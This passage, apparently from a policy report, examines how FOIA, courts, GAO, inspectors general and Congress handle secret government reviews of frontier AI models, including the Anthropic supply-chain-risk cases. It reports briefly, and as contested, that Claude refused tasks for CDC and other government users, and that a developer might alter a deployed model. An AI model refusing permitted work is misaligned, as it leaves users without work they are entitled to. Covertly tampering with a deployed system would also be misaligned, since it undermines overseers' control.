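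ONCD relies on this Act, whereas Congress has given several intelligence agencies broad secrecy statutes of their own. The Department of Justice's list of statutes that courts have accepted under Exemption 3 includes one that protects the organisation and functions of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In September 2025, a judge found that Exemptions 1 and 3 raised the same question in a case against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, namely whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods, according to a summary by the Department of Justice (2025). An intelligence agency that makes a mistake in classifying a record can often still withhold it under its own statute, but ONCD may have no comparable statute.

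### Exemption 4: whose information is the list of trusted partners?

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. ONCD claimed it for the 28 messages, saying the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted.

The leading case is *Argus Leader*, in which a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store received from the food stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before treating information as confidential. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court didn't decide whether the promise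 is always necessary.

On that test, the government has a good case for withholding the names. Companies often treat customer lists as private, and a rival could use one to find potential clients. Executive Order 14409 also calls for confidentiality terms when developers work with the government, so the government may well have promised confidentiality. Under ONCD's proposed rules, companies can mark information as confidential when they submit it, and the marking normally lasts ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Director Outlines Basic FOIA and Privacy Rules*.

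The best reply is that the messages contain the government's own decisions as well as customer names. A developer sent officials a list, and officials decided who could have the model, so the government didn't obtain that decision from a company. Suppose a developer proposed 30 customers and officials approved 22. Even if the 30 names are the developer's confidential information, the fact that officials refused eight of them is not.

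The government would answer that it can't reveal whom it approved without revealing who the customers are. That is true only of the names, so a judge could have them blacked out and order the release of the date, the developer, the model, the number of partners and any conditions that officials attached. Protect Democracy could also look for partners that have announced their own access, because a company can't claim to keep private something it has published. Exemption 4 therefore seems likely to protect many of the names, but not all 46 pages.

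Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to show that they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, unless the law prohibits disclosure. For a customer list, that would be harm to the company's business. The fact that publication might embarrass officials who had favoured a particular firm wouldn't be enough.

### Exemption 5: can a finished policy be deliberation?

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies if the government wouldn't have to give them to an opponent in ordinary litigation. ONCD relied on three privileges under this exemption. The deliberative process privilege protects the discussions that lead to a decision. The attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege protects documents that reflect the president's own decision-making.

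The deliberative process privilege applies only to material produced before a decision as part of the discussion about it. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency can use the privilege to withhold advice on what a policy should be, but not the policy it adopts. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Court added that a document is final if the agency treats it as its settled position, even if nobody labels it that way, and that a draft the agency drops is still a draft.

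Public evidence conflicts on whether the framework was finished. The copy in the index is dated 31 July, the day before the deadline officials said they had met, but Forlini described what companies saw on 4 August as a draft. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials had also defended the secrecy by citing the document's "evolving nature".

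That last argument would apply to every policy, since agencies can revise any of them. By September, OpenAI had put its Astra model through the government's review. If reviewers used the 31 July text, it was the working policy, even if they planned to change it. If they used a later version, a reasonable search should have found it, but it isn't in the index.

The meeting with companies also weakens the claim. AI companies aren't agencies, and they have their own interests in what the framework requires. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat documents exchanged with Native American tribes as internal, because the tribes were seeking scarce water for themselves. Courts also generally hold that officials waive these privileges for any document they voluntarily give to outsiders. This may be why ONCD didn't claim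 Exemption 5 for its messages to AI companies.

The presidential communications privilege is a more serious obstacle. It can cover final documents as well as drafts, and it covers each document in full, so the judge wouldn't order the release of separate paragraphs. In the case Garcia decided, America First Legal had asked for plans that 14 agencies wrote under President Biden's order on access to voting. A White House lawyer swore that the president's advisers had asked for the plans and used them to advise the president. The court accepted this and let the agencies withhold all the plans.

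Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, told the Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege". That goes too far, because the privilege covered the voting plans even though ordinary departments held them. It depended on who in the government had asked for the plans and what they were for.

The framework still differs from those plans. President Biden had ordered agencies to send ideas to a White House adviser, and many of the ideas came to nothing. President Trump ordered departments to create a framework with AI developers, and officials then presented it to companies. If the framework describes how the government will review models, it is more the result of a decision than advice on what to decide.

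Protect Democracy can also argue that the framework is "secret law". Garcia's opinion repeats that agencies may not build up a body of such law and apply it to the public while hiding it behind a privilege. The voting plans weren't secret law because they didn't bind anyone, and the government will say the same of a voluntary framework. But the court asked whether a document binds either a regulated party or the government's own subordinates. Even if companies can decline a review, the framework may bind federal staff by instructing them on how to carry one out. This seems to be Protect Democracy's strongest argument, though it depends on what those seven pages contain.

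The draft executive order is much harder to obtain. All three privileges plausibly apply, because it is a draft of a presidential document, predates the president's decision, and reportedly includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government recently made a similar claim in another lawsuit to withhold then Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo giving the legal justification for accepting an aircraft from Qatar. A White House official called this "standard procedure" for advice from cabinet secretaries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege to avoid turning over Qatari Air Force One memo* (2026). Courts could easily uphold both claims and still order the release of the framework.

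### Refusing to say whether records exist

Sometimes an agency won't produce an index. Instead, it gives a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that it has any records. Agencies do this when saying whether a record exists would itself reveal something exempt. The name comes from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that featured in a 1970s request to the CIA.

Millett's opinion concerned a typical case, in which a privacy group asked six agencies for records about surveillance involving 48 current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. If an agency had said "no records" for one member and refused to answer for another, readers could have guessed whose communications it had collected. The D.C. Circuit upheld the agencies' refusals to answer and confirmed that agencies don't have to search their files before refusing.

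The government can't sensibly refuse to confirm or deny that the framework exists, because the White House has announced it and the index lists it. Such a refusal, known as a Glomar response, is more likely if someone asks the NSA for its tests of a particular model. The NSA could say that even admitting to a test would reveal which systems it worries about or which companies cooperate with it. A developer's announcement that it had submitted a model probably wouldn't defeat that claim, since courts normally require the acknowledgement to come from the agency or someone authorised to speak for it. The requester wouldn't learn whether any records exist, let alone how many pages the government was withholding.

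### Other lawsuits over AI records

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) won one of the earliest such cases, against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress had created the commission in 2018 to recommend AI policy, and the commission argued that FOIA didn't apply to it. In December 2019 a judge in Washington ruled that it did, and refused to dismiss EPIC's demand for expedited processing. The next year the judge ruled that the commission also had to follow the federal law on open meetings. The government has little hope of arguing that FOIA doesn't cover ONCD, and the 2019 ruling is less help with the exemptions.

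The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) chose a more difficult target in April 2024, when it sued the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in New York. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) sought records on how the NSA uses AI and how this affects Americans' civil rights and liberties. The NSA can rely on a broadly worded 1959 statute protecting information about its activities, so the ACLU could have defeated a classification claim and still not received the records. Protect Democracy avoids much of this problem by suing ONCD and the Treasury and leaving out the benchmarks.

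In September 2026 the news organisation The War Horse sued the Defense Department for refusing to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI tools, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026). Some of the records may concern routine office work, and it would be harder to justify a claim that releasing those would harm national security than to justify the same claim about records of intelligence operations.

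Even a requester with a good case may wait for years. America First Legal sued for the voting plans in 2022 and lost its appeal in January 2025. The privacy group in the Glomar case filed its requests in January 2020 and got a final ruling from the D.C. Circuit in July 2025. If Protect Democracy's case took as long, the government would probably have reviewed several generations of models, and might have replaced the framework, before the public could read it.

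## How do courts decide a case when the evidence is classified?

A company that loses a contract or a licence because of a government decision can often challenge the decision itself in court instead of relying on FOIA. The agency then normally has to produce its administrative record, the file of documents that officials considered when they decided. The judge decides on that file, so government lawyers can't defend the decision with better reasons they think of later.

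Suppose an agency excludes an AI company from a contract because testers found its model easy to hijack. Normally, the company could read the test report and might reply that the testers used an old version. If the report is classified, the company probably can't read it, but the agency will still want the judge to rely on it.

### Evidence that only the judge sees

A court can review classified evidence ex parte, meaning that one side gives it to the judge and the other side does not see it. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), two Saudi pilots had lost their US flying certificates because the Transportation Security Administration considered them security risks. The agency didn't tell them its specific reasons. The D.C. Circuit judges read the classified evidence privately, as judges sometimes do in FOIA cases, and upheld the decision.

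Some statutes require this method. Under 41 U.S.C. § 1327, which covers challenges by technology suppliers that agencies have excluded as security risks, any classified part of the record goes only to the judges. The supplier gets the unclassified part, except for privileged material.

In the example of the hijacked model, a judge reading alone could check that the test report existed, that it predated the decision, and that its findings matched the agency's claims. The judge would be much less likely to notice that the testers had tested the wrong version, because the engineers who could point that out work for the company.

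### The right to see the unclassified evidence

*Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) concerned a company owned by two Chinese citizens that had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, close to a Navy training area. President Obama ordered the company to sell them on national security grounds but did not show it any of the evidence.

The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure, because the Constitution doesn't let the government take property without due process. Before making a final decision, the government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show the company the unclassified evidence, and let the company reply. The court didn't require the government to disclose anything classified.

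This right is more useful when the unclassified evidence contains the main reasons. If an AI company learned only that its model had "failed a security test", it would have little to respond to. If it also learned the date of the test and which version of the model was tested, it might be able to show that the test was out of date.

### Deciding without the secret evidence

A court can also leave the classified material out of its decision. A 2024 federal law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The government defended the law partly with classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone, relying mainly on the risk that China could obtain data about the app's 170 million American users. In a separate opinion, Justice Gorsuch welcomed the decision not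 to consider the classified evidence.

This is the fairest method for the losing side, which can read and dispute everything the court relied on. It works only if the public evidence is strong enough to decide the case. If the judges have already read the secret material, nobody outside the court can tell whether it influenced them.

### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a lawsuit, so neither side can use it. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber had crashed in Georgia in 1948 on a flight to test secret electronic equipment. The crash killed nine people, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The trial judge ordered the Air Force to hand over the report for the court to read in private. When it refused,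 the judge ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling without reading the report.

Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department responsible must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake, even the greatest need can't overcome the privilege.

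A lawsuit can sometimes continue without a secret document if there is other evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court did not make the Air Force hand over its report on a fatal plane crash, partly because the victims' widows could still question the surviving crew. But courts dismiss cases that they think can't be argued without the secret. In *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), an appeals court dismissed the claim of a German man who said the CIA had mistakenly abducted him and then abused him.

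The privilege can cover facts that have already leaked. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a Guantánamo detainee wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret CIA prison. Journalists and the European Court of Human Rights had already said the prison was in Poland, but the CIA had never confirmed it. The Supreme Court let the government block the contractors' testimony because it would amount to confirmation. By the same reasoning, the government might be able to stop a contractor from confirming a classified AI test result that newspapers had already reported.

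In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California said the FBI had used an informant to spy on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute tells judges to read certain secret records privately and decide whether the surveillance was legal. A lower court had held that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court disagreed, but did not decide whether the secrets justified dismissing the men's claims.

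The government normally can't use evidence it has withheld under the privilege, so the privilege helps it most when the other side needs the secret to prove its case. An agency whose own decision depends on a classified test would usually prefer to show the test to the judge ex parte, without the other side seeing it.

### Cleared lawyers and summaries

A judge can issue a protective order that lets lawyers with security clearances read the secret evidence. Lawyers for Guantánamo detainees, for example, read classified files in a secure room and usually can't discuss them with their clients, who may be the only people able to recognize a false statement. Britain's closed hearings have a similar problem.

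In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Treasury had frozen an Oregon charity's assets over alleged links to terrorism. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the Treasury should have offered the charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence, if it could do so safely. The charity still lost on this point because the judges thought the mistake hadn't changed the result.

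AI companies that do classified work are better placed than the charity to get access to a classified document, because some of their engineers may already have clearances. The government would still have to agree that those engineers need to see it.

Criminal courts have the most developed system. Before the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a defendant could threaten to reveal secrets at trial and hope that prosecutors would drop the charges. The Act makes both sides settle before the trial what the jury will hear. Prosecutors can ask the judge to let them replace a secret document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts it would tend to prove. The judge can accept a substitute at trial only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.

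If the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can throw out the charge or decide the disputed point against the government. In a civil case under *Reynolds*, secrecy usually hurts the person suing. Criminal defendants don't get all the classified evidence they ask for, though. In *United States v. Yunis* (1989), the D.C. Circuit refused to give an accused airline hijacker recordings of his own conversations with an informant because they wouldn't have helped his defence.

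The Act would apply if prosecutors charged someone with stealing a classified benchmark, but not if an AI company sued over a bad score on one.

### Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon

The most important court fight so far over a national security decision about an AI company involved no classified evidence, as far as the public files show. Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", and on 3 March he formally designated it as one under two statutes.

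Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each statute has its own route to a judge.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Docket | 3:26-cv-01996 | 26-1049 and 26-1162 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a covered product |
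| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

In the California case, the government filed the whole administrative record on the public docket, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no sealed or classified filings on the Washington docket through late August. Anthropic publicly filed a four-volume appendix of evidence in that case.

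Anthropic still had to sue before it saw the reasons. It received notice on 4 March, but according to its D.C. Circuit brief (Anthropic, 2026), the determination itself arrived only on 19 March. Nobody got a comparable file for the June directive on Anthropic's models, because export-control law excludes ordinary court review.

The only government reasoning in the California record was a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn statements that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model doesn't change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. The government offered no evidence against this and dropped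 the claim.

Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic could have cleared up the mistake beforehand if officials had shown it the memo. She relied partly on *Ralls* and on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The government must give an organisation notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before it applies such a label, unless it shows a specific need for urgency. Lin also held that open disagreement over contract terms wasn't sabotage by an adversary, and that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them.

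The dates in the record were also useful. Government lawyers cited a news article about an internal Anthropic memo, but their own index dated the article 4 March, a day after Hegseth's decision. Hegseth had also stated, as the statute requires, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had considered one.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation. The majority read "manipulate" to include such training, even with good motives, according to the National Law Review's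 *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress did not have this situation in mind, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The two courts interpreted some of the same events very differently, but their rulings don't directly contradict each other. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions because the statutes are different, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

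One was a set of refusals by Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The majority took such refusals as a sign that Claude might not perform when needed. Lin found that the CDC was using the commercial model, not the version built for national security work, and that Anthropic had promptly fixed the problem. The dispute over the military operation began when an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in it. The record didn't show what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

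The courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive. The majority, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without punishment, and that Hegseth acted only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that the contract restrictions had also been in place for two years without punishment, and that Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Because both courts worked from public evidence, outsiders can judge which argument is more convincing.

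The Pentagon's own tests of Claude would have helped the court more than the memo did. They could show whether the version the Pentagon used refused legitimate military tasks, and whether anything had changed between versions. But nothing in the California record addressed whether those tests could catch hidden changes. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and the government didn't claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

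Even with those results, the D.C. Circuit might have ruled the same way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned the claim about installed models in that court too. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. Lin had answered that concern by noting that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

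The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly given notice and reasons and then let Anthropic contest them. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice when there is an urgent national security interest. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic said the judges had excused procedural failings on the ground that an earlier chance to reply wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation and confirmed it in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), which gives some support to the view that an earlier reply would have made no difference. But officials may be harder to persuade once they have publicly committed to a decision.

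On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. Morse based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. The California court's permanent injunction blocks the other designation, and the government had taken no further action in that case by October, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*.

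### Who sees the evidence and who can answer it

| Method | Who sees the secret evidence | Who can answer it | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex parte submission | The judge and the government | Nobody on the other side | The result, sometimes with a redacted opinion |
| Disclosure of unclassified evidence (*Ralls*) | No one new; the affected party gets only the unclassified part | The affected party, on the unclassified part | Whatever the parties file openly |
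| Decision on the public record (*TikTok*) | Perhaps the judge, who doesn't rely on it | Both sides can answer everything the court uses | The full stated basis of the decision |
| State secrets privilege | The government, and sometimes the judge | Nobody, but the government can't normally use it either | That a secret exists, and a general reason for protecting it |
| Cleared lawyers | The judge and the lawyers | The lawyers, usually without their client's help | Redacted filings |
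| Classified Information Procedures Act | The judge, and often cleared defence lawyers | The defendant, working from a summary | Usually what the jury hears |

The best approach for a classified AI test is probably to give the company an unclassified summary with the model version, the date and the type of failure, and to let a cleared engineer and lawyer read the full report. The public would learn less, but someone who understood the model would have checked the evidence.

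### How far should judges defer?

Judges have good reasons to be cautious. As in FOIA cases, they know less about threats than officials do, and in AI cases they also know less than engineers about how a model might fail. Every extra reader of a secret makes a leak slightly more likely, and a mistaken disclosure can't be undone. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

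But officials also make mistakes, and one made a clear mistake in the Anthropic case. Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, warned in a memo that the company could interfere with installed models. Judges normally defer to experts like him, and the government dropped the claim only after Anthropic had read it and replied. If the memo had been classified and the judges had read it without Anthropic seeing it, they might well have believed it. They might also never have learned that the CDC was using a different version of Claude.

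*Reynolds* is the best-known warning about untested claims of secrecy. The Air Force declassified the accident report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead engineers found it online in 2000. The report contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. It described an engine fire, heat shields that the Air Force had failed to fit despite an order, and civilians who hadn't been properly briefed on how to escape from the aircraft. The widows, who had needed this evidence of negligence, had settled in 1953 for less than the trial judge awarded them.

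The families tried to reopen the case, accusing the government of deceiving the Supreme Court, but they lost. In *Herring v. United States* (2005), the Third Circuit appeals court held that the Air Force could have meant to protect details of how the B-29 worked, as well as the secret equipment. That reading isn't absurd, since the bomber was still in service when officials made the claim. One declassified report can't show how often such claims are wrong. But if the trial judge had read the report privately in 1950, as the judge had ordered, the widows would have had a much better chance of getting the pages about the heat shields.

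## What can Congress, the GAO and inspectors general see?

Judges must wait for someone to bring a case before they can see secret records, but GAO, the inspectors general inside most departments, and congressional committees don't. All of them have staff with security clearances, so classification alone doesn't block their access. But each can be refused some records, and several of these limits affect access to the offices behind the 2026 review framework.

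### GAO's right of access

Two sections of title 31 of the US Code give GAO most of its power. Section 717 lets it evaluate the results of any programme or activity that the government carries out under existing law. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can start a review without a request, and must start one if either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. Individual members can ask too, but GAO handles requests from committee leaders first.

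Under section 716, agencies must give GAO the information it requires about their duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances, and GAO may inspect their records. The section has no general exception for classified records, though GAO must keep them as confidential as the agency does.

If an agency refuses GAO access to records, GAO can send the agency's head a written request. If the agency still hasn't complied after 20 days, GAO can report the refusal to the president and Congress, wait another 20 days, and then sue. GAO therefore can't sue until at least 40 days after the written request.

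The law bars GAO from suing for records in three situations. GAO can't sue for records about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to the comptroller general. It also can't sue if the president or the White House budget director certifies both that an agency could withhold the record under FOIA's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

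These grounds are much narrower than the ones ONCD used to refuse Protect Democracy's request. ONCD claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for its messages naming trusted partners, and none of those would by itself stop GAO from suing. The framework is easier to withhold because ONCD also claimed Exemption 5, which covers deliberations. But the president or budget director would still have to certify that showing the seven-page text to cleared auditors could seriously impair the government, even though officials had already gone through it with AI companies.

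GAO has had little success suing for records. In 2002 it sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general had suffered no injury that a court could recognise. GAO didn't appeal. Congress passed a law in 2017 authorising GAO to sue for records, but a judge could still rule that the Constitution bars such a suit despite the law.

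GAO has less power over companies. It can subpoena a private party only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to see, such as the records of some government contractors. A developer that joins a voluntary review hasn't necessarily agreed to give GAO access to its records, so GAO would probably see the government's copy of a test result but not the developer's own files.

### The limits for intelligence agencies

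In 2011 the director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 114, which governs GAO's access to the intelligence agencies. It tells the agencies to cooperate with GAO and not to refuse a request just because an intelligence budget paid for the programme. But it says they generally shouldn't give GAO information for reviews of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities", which it lists as collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and funding. The congressional intelligence committees oversee these areas instead.

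The directive matters here because the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models the framework covers. Testing a commercial product isn't obviously intelligence collection. The NSA could argue that its benchmark tasks copy the methods it uses to break into foreign networks. That would be a good reason to withhold the tasks, but a weak reason to withhold the number of models tested, the test dates, or evidence that officials applied the same threshold to every model.

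Lack of demand has also limited GAO's work on intelligence. In 2008 David Walker, then comptroller general, told senators that GAO still had office space at the NSA but wasn't using it because it was getting no requests.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Inspector General Act gives inspectors general access to their own agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from outsiders. OpenAI, for example, may hold the only written account of some conversations with officials about the GPT-5.6 restriction. The Commerce Department's inspector general could subpoena OpenAI's notes if investigating the department's part in the approval.

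Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year. They can also report an especially serious problem to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days.

Some agency heads can stop an audit. The defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from starting or finishing an audit that needs access to operational plans, intelligence matters or other information whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The secretaries of the Treasury and homeland security have similar powers. The law requires that Congress be notified when any of the three uses this power.

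| Office | Role in AI reviews | Inspector general | Who can stop an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered | Its own and the Pentagon's | Defense secretary, for the Pentagon's |
| Treasury | Helps design the framework; leads GOLD EAGLE | Yes | Treasury secretary |
| CISA | Helps design the framework | Homeland Security's | Homeland security secretary |
| Commerce | Tests models; imposed the June export controls | Yes | No equivalent power |
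| ONCD and OSTP | Coordinate policy; asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None | Not applicable |

The last row shows the biggest gap. White House offices have no inspector general, so if GAO doesn't examine ONCD's part in a decision, only Congress can.

Inspectors general might also hesitate to audit a programme that the White House wants to keep private, because they could lose their jobs. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful because the president hadn't given Congress 30 days' notice with reasons, but didn't reinstate the officials who had sued.

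### Congressional committees

Members of Congress can receive classified information without a security clearance because of their office. Their staff need clearances, and the committees control who reads their files. By law, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Officials can give committees a classified annex with a public report, and Congress attaches classified annexes to some spending and intelligence bills.

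Several congressional committees share oversight of the review framework. The intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA, the homeland security committees oversee CISA, and other committees handle banking and export controls. A committee could see its own department's part of a review without knowing how the final decision was made.

A committee can subpoena documents or witnesses, normally with the support of its majority. The executive branch can resist for years, during which developers could release several generations of AI models. The House Judiciary Committee, for example, subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not interview him until June 2021.

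Congress can often get information faster by using its control over funding. In the defense bill for 2026, it withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over unedited videos of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could similarly make some of ONCD's budget conditional on receiving a list of reviewed models. The president would have to sign that bill, though refusing to sign a spending bill also has drawbacks.

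The public may not learn much even when members of Congress do. In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of them. The meetings were about policy and did not need the secrecy that protects a classified test.

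### What auditors have found about government AI

Official auditors have already examined military, intelligence and cybersecurity uses of AI.

| Audit | Main finding | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon inspector general, June 2020 | Military offices and contractors didn't consistently protect the data behind AI projects | A report with redactions |
| GAO, 2022 | The Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, without the classified ones | A full report about an incomplete list |
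| Pentagon and NSA inspectors general, 2022 | An evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI | Not the full report |
| GAO, February 2024 | One of two cybersecurity tools in Homeland Security's AI inventory wasn't AI; auditors found that the department had fully followed 4 of 11 recommended practices for the other | A full report |

GAO's 2024 audit is probably the most useful precedent, because it examined an agency's public claims about its AI. Homeland Security had listed two tools in its AI inventory without checking whether both used AI, and only one did. GAO also found that the department hadn't documented where that tool's data came from or assessed whether the data were reliable. Both tools belonged to CISA, which now helps run the frontier model reviews.

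These audits dealt mostly with inventories, procedures and security. GAO would find it much harder to judge whether the NSA had correctly measured a model's hacking ability, and might need outside specialists with clearances. It could more easily check whether reviewers recorded their decisions and followed their own rules.

### The order's silence about Congress

Executive Order 14409 doesn't require anyone to report to Congress and gives the GAO no role. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) lists both omissions and adds that outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to get the benchmark's criteria or results.

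The two omissions are real, but GAO's authority comes from statute, so a president can't remove it by leaving it out of an order. GAO could open a review of the framework on its own initiative, or a committee could require one. FOIA also still applies, though an agency can probably withhold the classified benchmark.

The omissions make oversight harder because someone in Congress has to ask for information, and has to know enough about the programme to ask the right questions. A duty to report would require the agencies to send figures on a fixed schedule, in a form that members could compare from year to year.

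*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes annual public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with unclassified summaries for Congress. If the agencies failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it. This last idea seems the most promising, because agencies often miss reporting deadlines when there is no penalty. But a president could change the rule if it were set by executive order, so Congress would need to pass it as a law.

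A GAO review wouldn't guarantee a public account. GAO normally lets the agency check a draft for classified or sensitive material, then publishes a version without that material. The audited agency therefore has a lot of influence over what the public reads, though Congress can get the full version.

### Letters from senators

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the heads of ONCD and OSTP on 26 June about the halt to CAISI's public reports (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing models but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published tests help American researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He cited CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, about five weeks before news of the halt. The halt continued after his letter.

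On 3 August five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent six senior officials a more detailed request. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by the Office of Sen. Schiff, contains nine questions. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

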